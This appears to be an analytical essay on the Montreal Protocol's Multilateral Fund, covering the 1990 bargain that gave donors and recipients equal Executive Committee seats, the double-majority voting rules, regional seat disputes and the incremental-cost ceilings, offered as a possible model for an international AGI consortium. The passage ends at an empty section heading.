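# Equal Votes for Donors and Recipients: The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund as a Model for an AGI Consortium

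## The ozone treaty and the 1990 bargain that created the Fund

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty under which states stop producing and using chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer. Governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and three halons, gases used to put out fires. The members have since added other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty.

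The treaty divides its members into two groups. A developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person per year is an "Article 5 party", named after the article that contains its terms. Article 5 parties get later deadlines and may receive money, so they are called "recipients" here. All other members are non-Article 5 parties, or "donors". Donors had to end their CFC consumption by 1996, with small exceptions for essential uses, while recipients had until 2010. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

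The money comes from the Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (the Fund). Donors finance it, and every three years the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members, agrees on a new budget, called a replenishment. The Fund pays incremental costs, the extra costs a country bears because it complies. If a refrigerator factory switches to a different coolant, the Fund may pay for the new filling equipment but not for the factory. According to the Fund, it also pays to close chemical plants, set up national ozone offices and train technicians and customs officers. A small Secretariat in Montreal runs its daily business. Four implementing agencies deliver most of the help: the World Bank and three UN bodies, which are the Environment Programme (UNEP), the Development Programme (UNDP) and the Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). UNEP is also the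 Treasurer, which receives the donors' contributions and passes them on to the agencies.

An Executive Committee of fourteen states sets the funding rules and approves projects. Donors and recipients hold seven seats each, and a contested vote needs a majority in both groups, regardless of how much each state pays. This parity is unusual in bodies that spend rich countries' money on poor ones. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study of institutional learning, calls it "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

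Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence envisage a consortium of states that would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. States outside the consortium would receive benefits in return for not building frontier AI themselves. The consortium's designers would have to decide whether those states get a vote on what they receive. Recipient countries have had an equal vote with donors in the Fund since 1990, so it is possible to ask what the votes achieved that the money alone would not have.

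### What the 1987 text held for India and China

The parties created the Fund at their second meeting, in London in June 1990. About 60 parties had joined the treaty by then, but India and China had not.

The 1987 terms gave developing countries little reason to join. A developing country under the 0.3-kilogram ceiling could delay the controls for ten years, but it had to stay under the ceiling in the meantime and then make the same cuts as everyone else. Governments had promised to make it easier for developing countries to get safe substitutes, but they had set up no fund to support this. The preamble recognised developing countries' needs "for these substances", meaning CFCs. In 1990 the parties deleted those three words and added additional money and access to technology. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints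 the old and new wording together.

UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records grievances that delegates from developing countries raised in London. One complained that his country had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota, and that the treaty would hold developing countries to a level 70 per cent below that of developed ones. Two others, from large food producers, said their economies depended heavily on refrigeration. Poor countries in 1990 had yet to build most of their refrigerators, and the cheap, familiar way to build them used CFCs.

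The voting rules gave developing countries another reason for caution. The parties can vote to tighten the deadlines for chemicals already on the list, and the result binds every member, including those that voted against it. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. In practice this gave a veto to the large consumers, which were industrial states. Any developing country that joined therefore accepted that others might later shorten its deadlines, under a rule that gave it less influence because it consumed little.

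Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, told the London meeting that the treaty's existing members accounted for over 90 per cent of world production and consumption of CFCs. India, China and the other countries outside the treaty therefore made up less than a tenth, and the danger was that their output would grow if they stayed out. Tolba reminded delegates that two of the absent states held over a third of mankind.

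India and China had about two billion people between them in 1990. If each person had used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the treaty's ceiling for recipients, the two countries would have consumed roughly 600,000 tonnes annually, or 6 million tonnes over ten years. One observer group in London estimated that UNEP's proposed schedule would allow the whole world about 5.5 million tonnes before the final phase-out, while another expected the amendments to lead to about 17 million. Indian and Chinese use at the ceiling would have doubled the world's remaining CFC output on the lower estimate and added a third on the higher one. Neither country could have built that much capacity at once, so these figures are an outer range rather than a forecast. Outside the treaty, though, neither country would have had a ceiling or a final phase-out date.

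This gave the two governments leverage. The donors knew they could eliminate their own CFCs and still fail to save the ozone layer. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the delegates on the first day that the controls could succeed only if all countries signed. She pledged at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

### A new fund or the World Bank

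In May 1989 the parties asked a working group to design a way to finance developing countries' compliance. Early the following year, *Study on the role that new or existing institutions might play* (Schmidt, 1990) set out for the group the issues governments would need to weigh in choosing institutions for the job. By the spring, most delegations had agreed that the money should be additional to existing aid and that the parties themselves should have authority over it.

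At the Geneva session in May 1990, one delegation wanted the money to come through the World Bank, out of the Bank's existing resources, with any further payments from donors being voluntary. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) does not name the delegation, but it records that every other delegate who spoke on the issue backed additional money and a fund with an executive committee of the parties. In a joint statement, China and the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, expressed "deep dismay" and urged the delegation to reconsider. They wanted grants, on top of existing aid, from a multilateral fund under the parties' control.

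The World Bank did not help the lone delegation's case. Its representative told the session that the Bank would take responsibility for investment programmes only if the funding was additional and came as grants or on concessional terms. The Bank had also proposed its own environmental facility, worth about $1.2 billion, to cover climate, biodiversity and water resources as well as ozone. This meant the ozone money could be placed inside the Bank. Tolba answered that the location did not matter so long as the parties decided who paid, wrote the guidelines and monitored their use.

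One of the two recurring disputes was over who would control the fund. A country's votes in the World Bank depend largely on its share of the Bank's capital, so putting the fund under the Bank's board would have given the donors control. In an assembly of the parties, each state has one vote. The recipients' phrase "under the control of the Parties" therefore meant shifting control away from the donors, although it did not yet mean equal seats.

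The other dispute was over whether the payments were aid or compensation. Donors choose to give aid and usually attach conditions, whereas compensation is owed. In London, several developed countries accepted that the polluter should pay, and several delegates asked for financing without conditions. In Geneva, some delegations still wanted contributions to be voluntary. The same dispute arose over how to set the donors' shares. One option was to charge each country according to its CFC consumption in 1986, which tracks responsibility for the damage. Another was to use the scale by which UN members pay for the UN's budget, which mostly tracks ability to pay. UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990), a note for delegates on what ministers still had to settle, recommended the consumption formula.

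Donors chose to divide contributions by the UN scale of assessments, and capped any one country's share at 25 per cent. Recipients claim money according to their costs, as they would under a compensation scheme, but what a donor pays doesn't depend on how much damage it did. Contributions became assessed shares rather than gifts, though it was not yet clear what anyone could do about a donor that failed to pay.

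Parity got into the text through a compromise by the chairman of the working group, the Finnish diplomat Ilkka Ristimäki. At the Geneva session he tabled a proposal for an executive committee with "balanced representation" of the two groups. All delegations welcomed the proposal as a basis for negotiation, although some had reservations about a few elements. The formal record does not name India or China as the author of the idea. Dividing votes by group had a precedent in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which already split its votes between rich industrial states, oil exporters and developing countries. UNEP's *The proposed tripartite functions in the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990), a note dated ten days after the session closed, compared that fund and three other existing bodies as possible models.

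### The text the parties adopted

In late May, Tolba's staff turned the compromise into treaty language. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) and draft articles from the same week included the seven-and-seven committee but lacked most of the provisions that later made it powerful. The final text, which the parties adopted by consensus on 29 June, differed on several points.

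| Point | UNEP's drafts, late May 1990 | Final text, 29 June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | Seven experts from each group | Seven states from each group |
| Who picks them | The Meeting of the Parties | Each group picks its own, and the Meeting endorses them |
| Vote on the Fund's budget if consensus fails | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with a majority in each group |
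| Recipients' duty to phase out | "Subject to" money and technology | The duty stands, but the capacity to fulfil it "will depend upon" money and technology |
| Basis of donors' shares | UN scale or 1986 consumption | UN scale, with a cap of 25 per cent |

The change in the budget vote protected recipients from the donors' financial power, but it also protected donors from being outvoted. In the scale of contributions for 1991 to 1993, 35 states were due to pay and 23 were exempt as recipients. Under the May draft, the donors could not have carried a two-thirds vote alone, but they could have blocked one. However, Tolba counted a hundred UN members that had not yet joined, most of them developing countries. Once they joined, the 35 donors would have made up less than a quarter of the membership, and recipients could have set the donors' bill without a single donor vote. The double majority,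 a rule that requires a majority in each of two groups, prevented this.

The parties also applied the same principle outside the Fund. They replaced the 1987 requirement that a vote to tighten the deadlines represent half of total consumption with a requirement for separate majorities of donors and recipients. This may have mattered as much as the Committee did to a country considering joining, because donors could no longer shorten its deadlines over the opposition of most recipients.

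Article 10 requires the parties to set up a financial mechanism to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of recipients, with contributions additional to other transfers. Article 10A requires each party to take every practicable step to ensure that the best safe substitutes reach recipients quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". Some recipients had asked for a stronger commitment. One delegation had wanted technology free of charge. Another objected that rich countries could pass laws to stop the export of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology.

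Article 5 then links recipients' compliance to donors' support. Under the May draft, a recipient could have argued that it had no duty at all if no money came. The parties softened this in paragraph 5, which acknowledges only that recipients' ability to comply will depend on the money and the technology. Under paragraph 6, a recipient that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because other parties have not done enough under Articles 10 and 10A may notify the treaty's secretariat in writing. The next Meeting of the Parties must consider the case and decide what to do. Between the notification and that meeting, paragraph 7 bars anyone from invoking the non-compliance procedure against the recipient.

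The protection lasts until the meeting that takes up the case, and longer only if the parties vote to extend it, which also requires the double majority. If donors and recipients deadlock, the protection lapses by default and the recipient's duties remain. The clause thus gives recipients less of a way out of their duties than it may seem to. It did give them a public way to blame donors for a shortfall, and a delay during which no one could bring non-compliance proceedings against them.

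Article 4 is the stick. It restricts trade with any state outside the treaty, and the restrictions arrive in stages:

- From 1 January 1990, members ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members.
- From 1 January 1993, they also ban exports of these chemicals to non-members.
- By 1992 they draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and a year after the list takes effect they ban imports of those products from non-members.
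- By 1994 they decide whether it is feasible to do the same for goods that manufacturers make with the chemicals but that do not contain them.

The import ban dated from the 1987 treaty, under which members only had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members. Before the London meeting, some governments wanted to forbid those exports. The parties kept the word "discourage", but they strengthened other parts and extended the whole scheme to the newly listed chemicals, with later dates.

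The parties set up an interim Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which they could raise by up to $80 million when more countries joined. The final text does not name India or China in this provision, but the planning figures included them. In May UNEP had put the capital needs of existing members at around $120 million and those of a longer list, including India, China and Brazil, at a further $100 to 120 million. Administration and technical assistance brought the total to $240 to 260 million, while a later American estimate was $150 to 200 million. The first $160 million fell near the bottom of the American range, and the full $240 million matched the low end of UNEP's. The extra $80 million was in effect a payment for the entry of the large states still outside, and donors would owe it only if those states joined.

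These were small amounts for individual donors. The United States, whose share was capped at 25 per cent, pledged $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. The European Economic Community, a party to the Protocol alongside its twelve member states, said it could not contribute, and the other donors' shares rose slightly.

The supporters of the World Bank won some concessions. A major potential contributor, again unnamed in UNEP's report of the London meeting, accepted the Fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy, used the World Bank for investments and set no precedent for other negotiations. It got most of this. The parties planned a secretariat of ten professional staff and invited the Bank to manage the investment programme under the Committee's authority. They also declared the mechanism to be "without prejudice" to future arrangements on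 other environmental issues, both in the amendment and in UNEP's *Decision II/8*. That separate decision let the interim Fund start in January 1991 without waiting for governments to ratify the amendment. Within two years, Patlis (1992) nevertheless described the Fund, in the subtitle of *The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol*, as a prototype for protecting the global environment.

After the parties adopted the amendment, India's delegate told the meeting that the original text had discriminated against developing countries. She said the new one met many of their concerns, so she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate saw useful progress and would recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

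### Was parity the price of entry?

There are two competing accounts of why India and China joined the treaty. In one, donors had to grant the equal vote to get them to join. In the other, the trade limits would have brought them in anyway, and the Fund, including its equal vote, made that outcome look fairer.

It helps to write down what a government in their position had to weigh. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *B* the country's own benefit from the ozone that its restraint protects (restraint being a promise not to do something it could do), *T* the trade it would lose by staying out, and *M* the funding on offer, of which it expects to collect a share *p*. The country gains by joining if

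*B* + *T* + *pM* > *C*

On the trade account, *T* was large enough for *M* to be zero. On the parity account, *p* would have been too low without equal votes, however generous the headline sum. A third, intermediate possibility is that the money was necessary but the votes were not.

The best evidence for the trade account is that more than twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, joined the treaty before the Fund existed. A few may have been counting on money, since talks about it had begun in 1989. But some governments were not waiting for a share of *M*. Singapore, Malta, Panama, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had joined even though they were on the list of countries that had to pay, and so expected neither grants nor later deadlines. At London, the delegate of another developing country, which was still outside the treaty, complained that its consumption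 per head left it caught between the two sets of rules, and he asked the parties to find a way to let such countries in.

India and China differed from most of them in the size of *T*. An import ban hurts a country that sells CFCs or refrigerators abroad, and an export ban hurts one that has to import CFCs. Either ban hurts a country less if it has a huge home market and its own chemical plants. The observers at London included SRF, an Indian chemical company in the refrigerant business. When the London meeting opened, the import ban had been in force for six months, and neither government had changed its position.

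That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the heavier measures were still to come. Both countries joined before the export ban took effect on 1 January 1993, which is consistent with either fear of the ban or attraction to the Fund. A government that intends to join eventually also has good reason to wait while others are still raising their offer. India's and China's absence in June 1990 therefore shows that they wanted better terms, but not that they would have stayed out for good without them. The trade limits may even have lowered the cost of the bargain, since the larger *T* is, the smaller the payment needed to make joining worthwhile.

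India's and China's own statements point to money and technology. One non-member's delegation told the meeting that the Fund was only temporary and that agreement on technology was not assured, but said it would seriously consider joining. China and the Group of 77 had asked for additional grants. Neither India nor China is on record in London as citing the trade bans as a reason, but diplomats seldom say publicly that they have given in to a threat. The later study *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that access to the Fund was a major reason China ratified. In June 1991, a year after the bargain, the parties met in Nairobi and welcomed an announcement from China, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1991).

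The money therefore mattered to China's decision to join, and very probably to India's. The argument that trade limits alone would have been enough seems strong for a number of smaller countries but is not convincing for these two. None of this is yet evidence for equal seats, which no government in the meeting records made a condition of joining. Recipients asked for control by the parties, and at London several of them preferred an executive committee under the parties' direct authority. They wanted a say, but they might have accepted less than half the seats. India and China did not have seats of their own at first. The first seven recipients on the Committee were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela, all of which were already parties to the Protocol.

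The proposal that failed in Geneva combined control by the Bank with a refusal of new money, so recipients had two reasons to reject it, and its failure doesn't show whether they would have rejected donor control alone. Nobody in the summary records asked India or China whether they would accept the full $240 million in grants under a committee in which donors held most of the votes. Such records leave out private conversations, so someone may have asked privately.

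Still, there is a good argument that parity helped persuade developing countries to join, through its effect on *p*. The money on offer was modest and covered three years, while the duties would last for decades. Nobody in London could tell India what it would receive in 2000. The parties promised to meet all "agreed" incremental costs, so the value of the promise depended on the process for agreeing on them. If donors had controlled that process, they could have kept the promise while agreeing to very little. With half the seats and a majority of their own group needed for any contested decision, recipients could at least stop the donors from writing narrow rules alone. The new vote on deadlines had a similar effect on *C*, by making it harder for others to raise the cost of membership after a country had joined.

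On this reading, parity was a guarantee attached to the payment, and a government that distrusted the donors would have valued it highly, though how highly is a matter of judgement. China's delegate joined the protest against the Geneva proposal only seven weeks before he recommended ratification. This suggests to me that his government cared where the money was held, more than that it was echoing other countries' demands. The amendment only outlines what would count as an incremental cost. The parties attached an indicative list, from patents and retraining to the early retirement of plants, and under the terms of reference in UNEP's *Annex IV* they left the criteria for individual projects to the Committee's fourteen members.

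## Who sits on the Executive Committee and how its votes are counted

The fourteen members work under terms of reference that the Meeting of the Parties adopted in 1997 and has since amended twice. The current version is the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. Each member serves for one calendar year. No state has a permanent seat, but a group may pick the same state any number of times.

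Under the interim Fund's rules, each group could divide its seats as it chose (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex VI*). In 2004 the parties adopted a decision on equitable geographical representation (Ozone Secretariat, *Decisions on Executive Committee*), and the terms now divide the recipients' seats by region. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two seats each. The seventh seat rotates among those three regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The terms do not divide the donors' seats by region.

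The table shows the members for 2025 and 2026, whom the parties endorsed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* and *Decision XXXVII/19*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients: Africa | Lesotho, Togo | Cameroon, Lesotho |
| Recipients: Asia and the Pacific | Bahrain, China | India, Kuwait |
| Recipients: Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Cuba | Brazil, Cuba, Mexico |
| Recipients: Eastern Europe and Central Asia | Kyrgyzstan | None |
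| Donors | Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden, United States | Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan, United States |
| Chair | Italy | Lesotho |
| Vice-chair | Lesotho | Australia |

The rotating seat went to Kyrgyzstan in 2025 and to a third Latin American or Caribbean state in 2026. China and India, the countries whose entry had mattered most in 1990, each sat in only one of those two years, so neither is sure of having a vote when the Committee considers its projects. When they do sit, the terms do not bar them from voting on their own requests. The Committee has widened participation a little by letting each member bring in other countries from its region, but there are still only fourteen votes.

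Each year one of the two groups chooses the chair from among its members and the other chooses the vice-chair, and they swap roles the following year. Under the interim rules, the Secretariat had to agree the provisional agenda with both officers, which gave each group a say in what the Committee discussed.

### What the fourteen members may decide

The Committee largely controls how the money is spent once donors have pledged it. It writes the criteria that projects must meet, draws up the Fund's budget and divides the money among the implementing agencies. It approves each country's programme for complying with the treaty and every project in that programme with incremental costs above $500,000. Smaller requests do not need its approval, but a recipient can ask the Committee to review a decision on one if it disagrees.

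The Committee also reviews the performance of the agencies that spend the money, and checks each year whether donors' direct aid to recipients may count towards their contributions. It nominates the head of the Fund's Secretariat, who reports to the Committee, and UNEP's executive director makes the appointment. The agencies have no vote. One delegation in 1990 had wanted to put the World Bank in charge of the money, but under the interim rules the Bank attended as an observer and took part in the discussion only when the chair invited it to.

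The Committee has extended these powers to new purposes. In June 2026 it agreed to fund pilot projects for stations that measure the controlled chemicals in the air, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental talks. But the Meeting of the Parties still decides the size of the Fund's budget and the phase-out deadlines.

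### Ten votes, with at least four from each group

The members must try to reach consensus first. If "all efforts at consensus have been exhausted", a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the recipients and a majority of the donors.

When all fourteen vote, two-thirds means ten, because nine votes are only 64 per cent. A majority of seven is four. If *r* recipients and *d* donors vote yes, the proposal passes when

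*r* + *d* ≥ 10, *r* ≥ 4 and *d* ≥ 4

Any five members can therefore block a proposal, since only nine votes remain. Four members can also block it if they all belong to the same group, because only three others in that group can then vote in favour.

The requirement for a majority in each group rules out few of the combinations that would pass under a plain two-thirds rule. Fourteen members can split between yes and no in 16,384 ways, and in 1,471 of these at least ten members vote yes, which is enough for two-thirds. The group requirement rules out only the 70 cases (35 for each group) in which one group is unanimous and exactly three members of the other join it, leaving 1,401 winning combinations. These are counts of what is possible and not probabilities, since countries with similar interests tend to vote together. Under the group requirement, a united group needs four members of the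 other group to join it instead of three.

Most of the recipients' protection on a full Committee therefore comes from the number of seats combined with the two-thirds threshold. The seven donors cannot reach ten votes by themselves, but if they held ten of the fourteen seats, they could pass any decision under a plain two-thirds rule. The threshold also protects minorities made up of members from both groups. With a simple majority in each group and no two-thirds rule, eight votes could be enough, and 4,096 combinations of yes votes would pass a decision.

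The group requirement matters more when members are missing. A member that abstains or stays away isn't counted, so the thresholds fall. Suppose seven recipients and only four donors vote. A two-thirds majority then requires eight votes, which the recipients could reach with one donor's support. The proposal would still fail, because a majority of the four donors is three. Of the 232 combinations of yes votes that meet the two-thirds threshold, the group requirement rules out 52, more than a fifth, compared with less than a twentieth when the full Committee votes.

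If a fourth donor left, two-thirds of the remaining ten votes would be seven, and only the group requirement would stop the seven recipients from spending the donors' money without any donor's consent. The same requirement would stop the donors from deciding alone if four recipients were missing. Poorer countries are more likely to struggle with the cost of sending someone, but the Fund makes their absence less likely by paying the travel and living expenses of recipients' delegates.

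The parties adopted the same formula in 1990 for votes on deadlines (Article 2(9)) and on the Fund's budget (Article 10(9)). It has a much larger effect in the Meeting of the Parties than on the Committee. Roughly three-quarters of the 198 parties are now recipients, so only the group requirement protects donors in the Meeting, whereas on a full Committee the equal seats already provide most of that protection.

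### What happens when a vote fails

Equal power to block decisions does not give donors and recipients equal bargaining strength, because a failed vote may suit one group better than the other. If a funding request fails, the Fund releases no money, but the recipient's deadline still applies. The recipient must then find the money elsewhere or risk missing the deadline.

Suppose converting a factory costs $1 million and four of the seven donors will support no more than $600,000. Those four can block the full amount. Four recipients can block the lower offer, but then the factory gets nothing. Unless the recipients expect a better offer at the next meeting, they have good reason to accept $600,000, even with an equal vote.

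Donors also lose something when they refuse a project, because they finance the Fund to get rid of the chemicals and a refusal may leave a factory using them for longer. They get no immediate refund, but money the Committee doesn't spend can reduce their later contributions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that about half of the $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026 was left over from the previous three years, mainly because of the pandemic.

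According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the United States repeatedly said at the Meeting of the Parties in November 2025 that the last budget had been too large and that the Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The United States had a seat on the Committee at the time and would keep it in 2026. Its remark may have been only a forecast, since countries can be slow to prepare projects. But the United States could also help to block projects, so the remark reminded recipients that they would get only the money the Committee approved, whatever the budget.

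When the Committee votes on a funding rule rather than a project, a failed vote leaves the existing rule in place. If that rule covers a cost that donors want to stop covering, recipients can use their votes to keep the rule. Four donors could still block individual projects that meet it, but refusing money that the Committee's own criteria allow is harder to defend than a stricter rule. When a chemical is new to the treaty and the Committee has no rules for it yet, donors regain the advantage, because no projects can be funded until the two groups agree on rules.

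Recipients are strongest when the Meeting of the Parties votes on earlier deadlines. If the vote fails, the old deadlines stand, so a country that wants more time loses nothing by voting no. The same voting formula therefore gives recipients more control over how quickly they must give up a chemical than over how much money they receive for doing so.

### Disputes over regional seats

The donors' seats have no formal regional split, but the Eastern European group, one of the UN's regional groups, was expected to propose someone for 2026 and did not. *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) describes the quarrel behind this, which came into the open at the Nairobi meeting in November 2025.

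Kyrgyzstan told the meeting that some members of the group were trying to exclude it and four other Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) and stop them from nominating candidates. It said the five had taken part in the group for over thirty years and suggested renaming the group to mention the Caucasus and Central Asia. China and Russia supported the Central Asian states. The European Union and several of its eastern members replied that a meeting on the ozone treaty was the wrong place to discuss the membership of regional groups. When the United States asked whether states could choose their own group, the Ozone Secretariat answered that the group concerned decides whom to admit.

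The donors thus had six candidates for seven seats, and the terms of reference contain no rule for a group that cannot fill all of its seats. Kazakhstan nominated itself, nobody objected, and the meeting approved it by acclamation. An empty seat would have made it easier for donors to veto a proposal. A majority of six is still four, so three donors could have blocked it instead of four.

Kazakhstan's election also shows how broad the donor category is, since its vote counts as much as that of the United States. Kyrgyzstan, its ally in the quarrel, is a recipient. The State of Palestine has been seeking Article 5 status, which would give it access to the Fund. The Nairobi meeting put off the question for a year at Palestine's suggestion, and the United States and Israel repeated their general reservations.

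The dispute over regional groups continued in Bangkok in July 2026, where Kazakhstan asked the parties to keep recognising the Central Asian states as part of the Eastern European group. The Secretariat said that no country could be forced to change groups, but repeated that each group determines its own members. As a compromise, one party proposed that the group could nominate Central Asian states as officers of the treaty's meetings if all 23 of its members agreed. Several other parties rejected this because they wanted full membership that did not depend on anyone's consent, and the working group passed the matter to the next Meeting of the Parties.

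That meeting took place in Kigali in November 2026. *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language news site EcoPortal, calls the group's name and composition the most controversial subject there. Some delegations again appealed to established practice, and others to each group's right to decide for itself. The article mentions no settlement.

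Equal seats for donors and recipients do little to settle a dispute of this kind, because each side includes states from both groups. The double majority does not protect a state that its own group or region decides to leave out.

### A voting rule that the Committee seems never to have used

As of 2005, the Committee had never held a vote. There is good reason to think this is still true, although the more recent evidence is indirect. In July 2026 Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told delegates in Bangkok that she hoped they could settle a disputed election without a vote, "which would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", in the words of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. She was talking about the Meeting of the Parties, and the Committee has its own secretariat, but as head of the treaty's secretariat she would probably know if the Committee had ever voted.

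By then the Committee had met 98 times. At its June 2026 meeting it took at least 62 decisions, judging by the number on the decision about monitoring stations. A group that has to agree on that many matters in a few days, and will meet again within months, has a reason to avoid votes, because a member that loses on one item can make trouble on the others.

The voting rule itself provides another reason. If the donors all want one thing and the recipients another, both know that a vote would fail, so nobody gains by calling one. The absence of votes could therefore mean that members agreed, but it could just as easily mean that they dropped or watered down every proposal that lacked support in one of the groups. If donors had held ten seats, they could have called a vote and won, and recipients would have negotiated with that in mind. The equal seats could have shaped thousands of decisions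 without a vote, though we can't tell how often they did from the record of consensus alone.

The voting rule might also restrain lone objectors, even if it is never used. If every decision needed unanimity, each of the fourteen members would have a veto. Under the actual rule, ten members can override the other four if a majority of each group votes in favour. A lone objector who knows this has reason to settle early, but four objectors from the same group have less reason because they can block the decision.

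This works only if members believe a vote could happen, and the terms of reference do not say who decides when efforts at consensus have been exhausted. After 35 years without a vote, a lone objector might reasonably doubt that anyone would call one. The election that worried Seki suggests such doubts are justified, at least in the Meeting of the Parties.

The dispute began in Nairobi, shortly after Kazakhstan won its seat, when Czechia nominated itself for the Implementation Committee, a separate body that examines possible breaches of the treaty. Russia, supported by Kyrgyzstan, objected that the parties should elect only candidates whom the regional groups had formally nominated. As Sollberger and colleagues recount, other delegates pointed out that Kazakhstan had just nominated itself without opposition. Twenty-four states spoke in favour of including Czechia. The chair suspended the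 meeting for 90 minutes and then tried several compromises, which Russia rejected. Shortly after midnight, the parties agreed to leave the matter to an extraordinary meeting the following year.

Before that meeting opened in July 2026, the Eastern European group agreed on a different candidate, Azerbaijan, and the parties approved it by acclamation. The two states that openly opposed Czechia had helped to delay the election by eight months, and Czechia did not get the seat. It is uncertain whether Czechia would have won a vote, since only four of the states that spoke for it were recipients and most recipients said nothing. The election was also for a different body, so it is weak evidence of how the Committee handles money. But if the Committee's members are as reluctant to vote as the parties were in Nairobi, a single determined state may have more power over a project than the terms of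 reference give it, whichever group it belongs to.

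## Deciding which costs the Fund pays

The 1990 amendment promised recipients "all agreed incremental costs", and the Committee's members have argued about that phrase ever since. In principle, a company should end up neither richer nor poorer for giving up a controlled chemical, but nobody can observe what it would have spent otherwise. If a factory replaces a worn-out machine with a new one that works with a safe coolant, part of the price goes to protecting the ozone layer and part buys a machine the owner would soon have needed anyway. Each rule the Committee writes changes how the price is divided between the two, and therefore how much the Fund pays.

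### What a refrigerator factory can claim

Suppose a factory fills household refrigerators with 50 tonnes of an HFC each year, and its owner wants to switch to isobutane, a gas that hardly warms the climate but burns easily. The costs in the table are invented, but the ceiling comes from the HFC rules that the Committee agreed in December 2024 (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
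| New filling equipment, gas detectors and ventilation | $500,000 |
| Extra cost of suitable compressors | + $250,000 |
| Saving on cheaper coolant | − $100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $650,000 |
| Cost per kilogram of HFC phased out (50,000 kg) | $13.00 |
| Ceiling for household refrigeration | $13.76 |
| Deduction for 20 per cent foreign ownership | − $130,000 |
| Grant | $520,000 |

The equipment is a capital cost, which the owner pays once. The compressors and coolant are operating costs, which recur with every refrigerator. The Fund covers operating costs only for a limited period. Here they come to a net $150,000, or $3 per kilogram, and the rules allow up to $5.75. If the new coolant made production cheaper overall, the Fund would subtract the saving from the grant. It also reduces the grant in proportion to the share of the company owned by people or firms from donor countries, because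 the money is meant for recipients.

The last test is the cost-effectiveness threshold, a ceiling on what the Fund pays per kilogram. If the ventilation cost $150,000 more, the conversion would come to $16 per kilogram. The ceiling would limit the Fund to $688,000 before any deduction for ownership, and a wholly locally owned company would have to pay the other $112,000 itself.

MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that finance international organisations, assessed the Fund in *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020). It found that staff apply the incremental-cost principle rigorously and that there was little room to improve the costing. It also noted that companies do not recover the full cost of converting.

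### The price ceilings of 1995

In its early years, the Committee had no common price list for judging projects. A small working group that included the Committee's vice-chair, the four agencies and the Secretariat looked for ways to make the Committee's work more transparent. According to UNEP, in 1995 the Committee endorsed the group's proposals for clearer decisions and "an agreed set of cost ranges". In March of that year, about four years after the Fund opened, the Committee adopted its first thresholds, industry by industry.

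Donors had an interest in ceilings on cost per kilogram, because a fixed budget then removed more of the chemicals. Recipients' interests differed, because converting a big factory costs less per kilogram than converting a small workshop. A ceiling therefore favours countries with large manufacturers and leaves others with projects that are too expensive to qualify.

The small companies did come last. In *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, a case study for the World Bank's evaluation department, Kelly (2004) found that the Fund spent its first decade on large, easily identified factories and then faced countless small ones. She called it regrettable that the Fund had not worked out an equitable strategy for them at the start. The agencies later got around the problem with "umbrella" projects, which combine many small companies in one application so that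 the ceiling applies to their average cost.

Giving recipients as a group equal votes with donors could not settle a conflict of interest among the recipients, and the larger ones were better placed to be heard. According to Kelly, by 2004 an informal arrangement gave the United States, Japan and at least one of China and India a seat at every meeting, while smaller countries took turns.

The 1995 ceiling for household refrigeration was $13.76 per kilogram. In December 2024 the Committee chose the same figure for HFCs, although American consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1995. Equipment may have become cheaper, so factories are not necessarily worse off. But inflation lowers the real value of a dollar ceiling every year unless donors and recipients agree to raise it, so a failed vote favours donors.

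### Paying for the same factory twice

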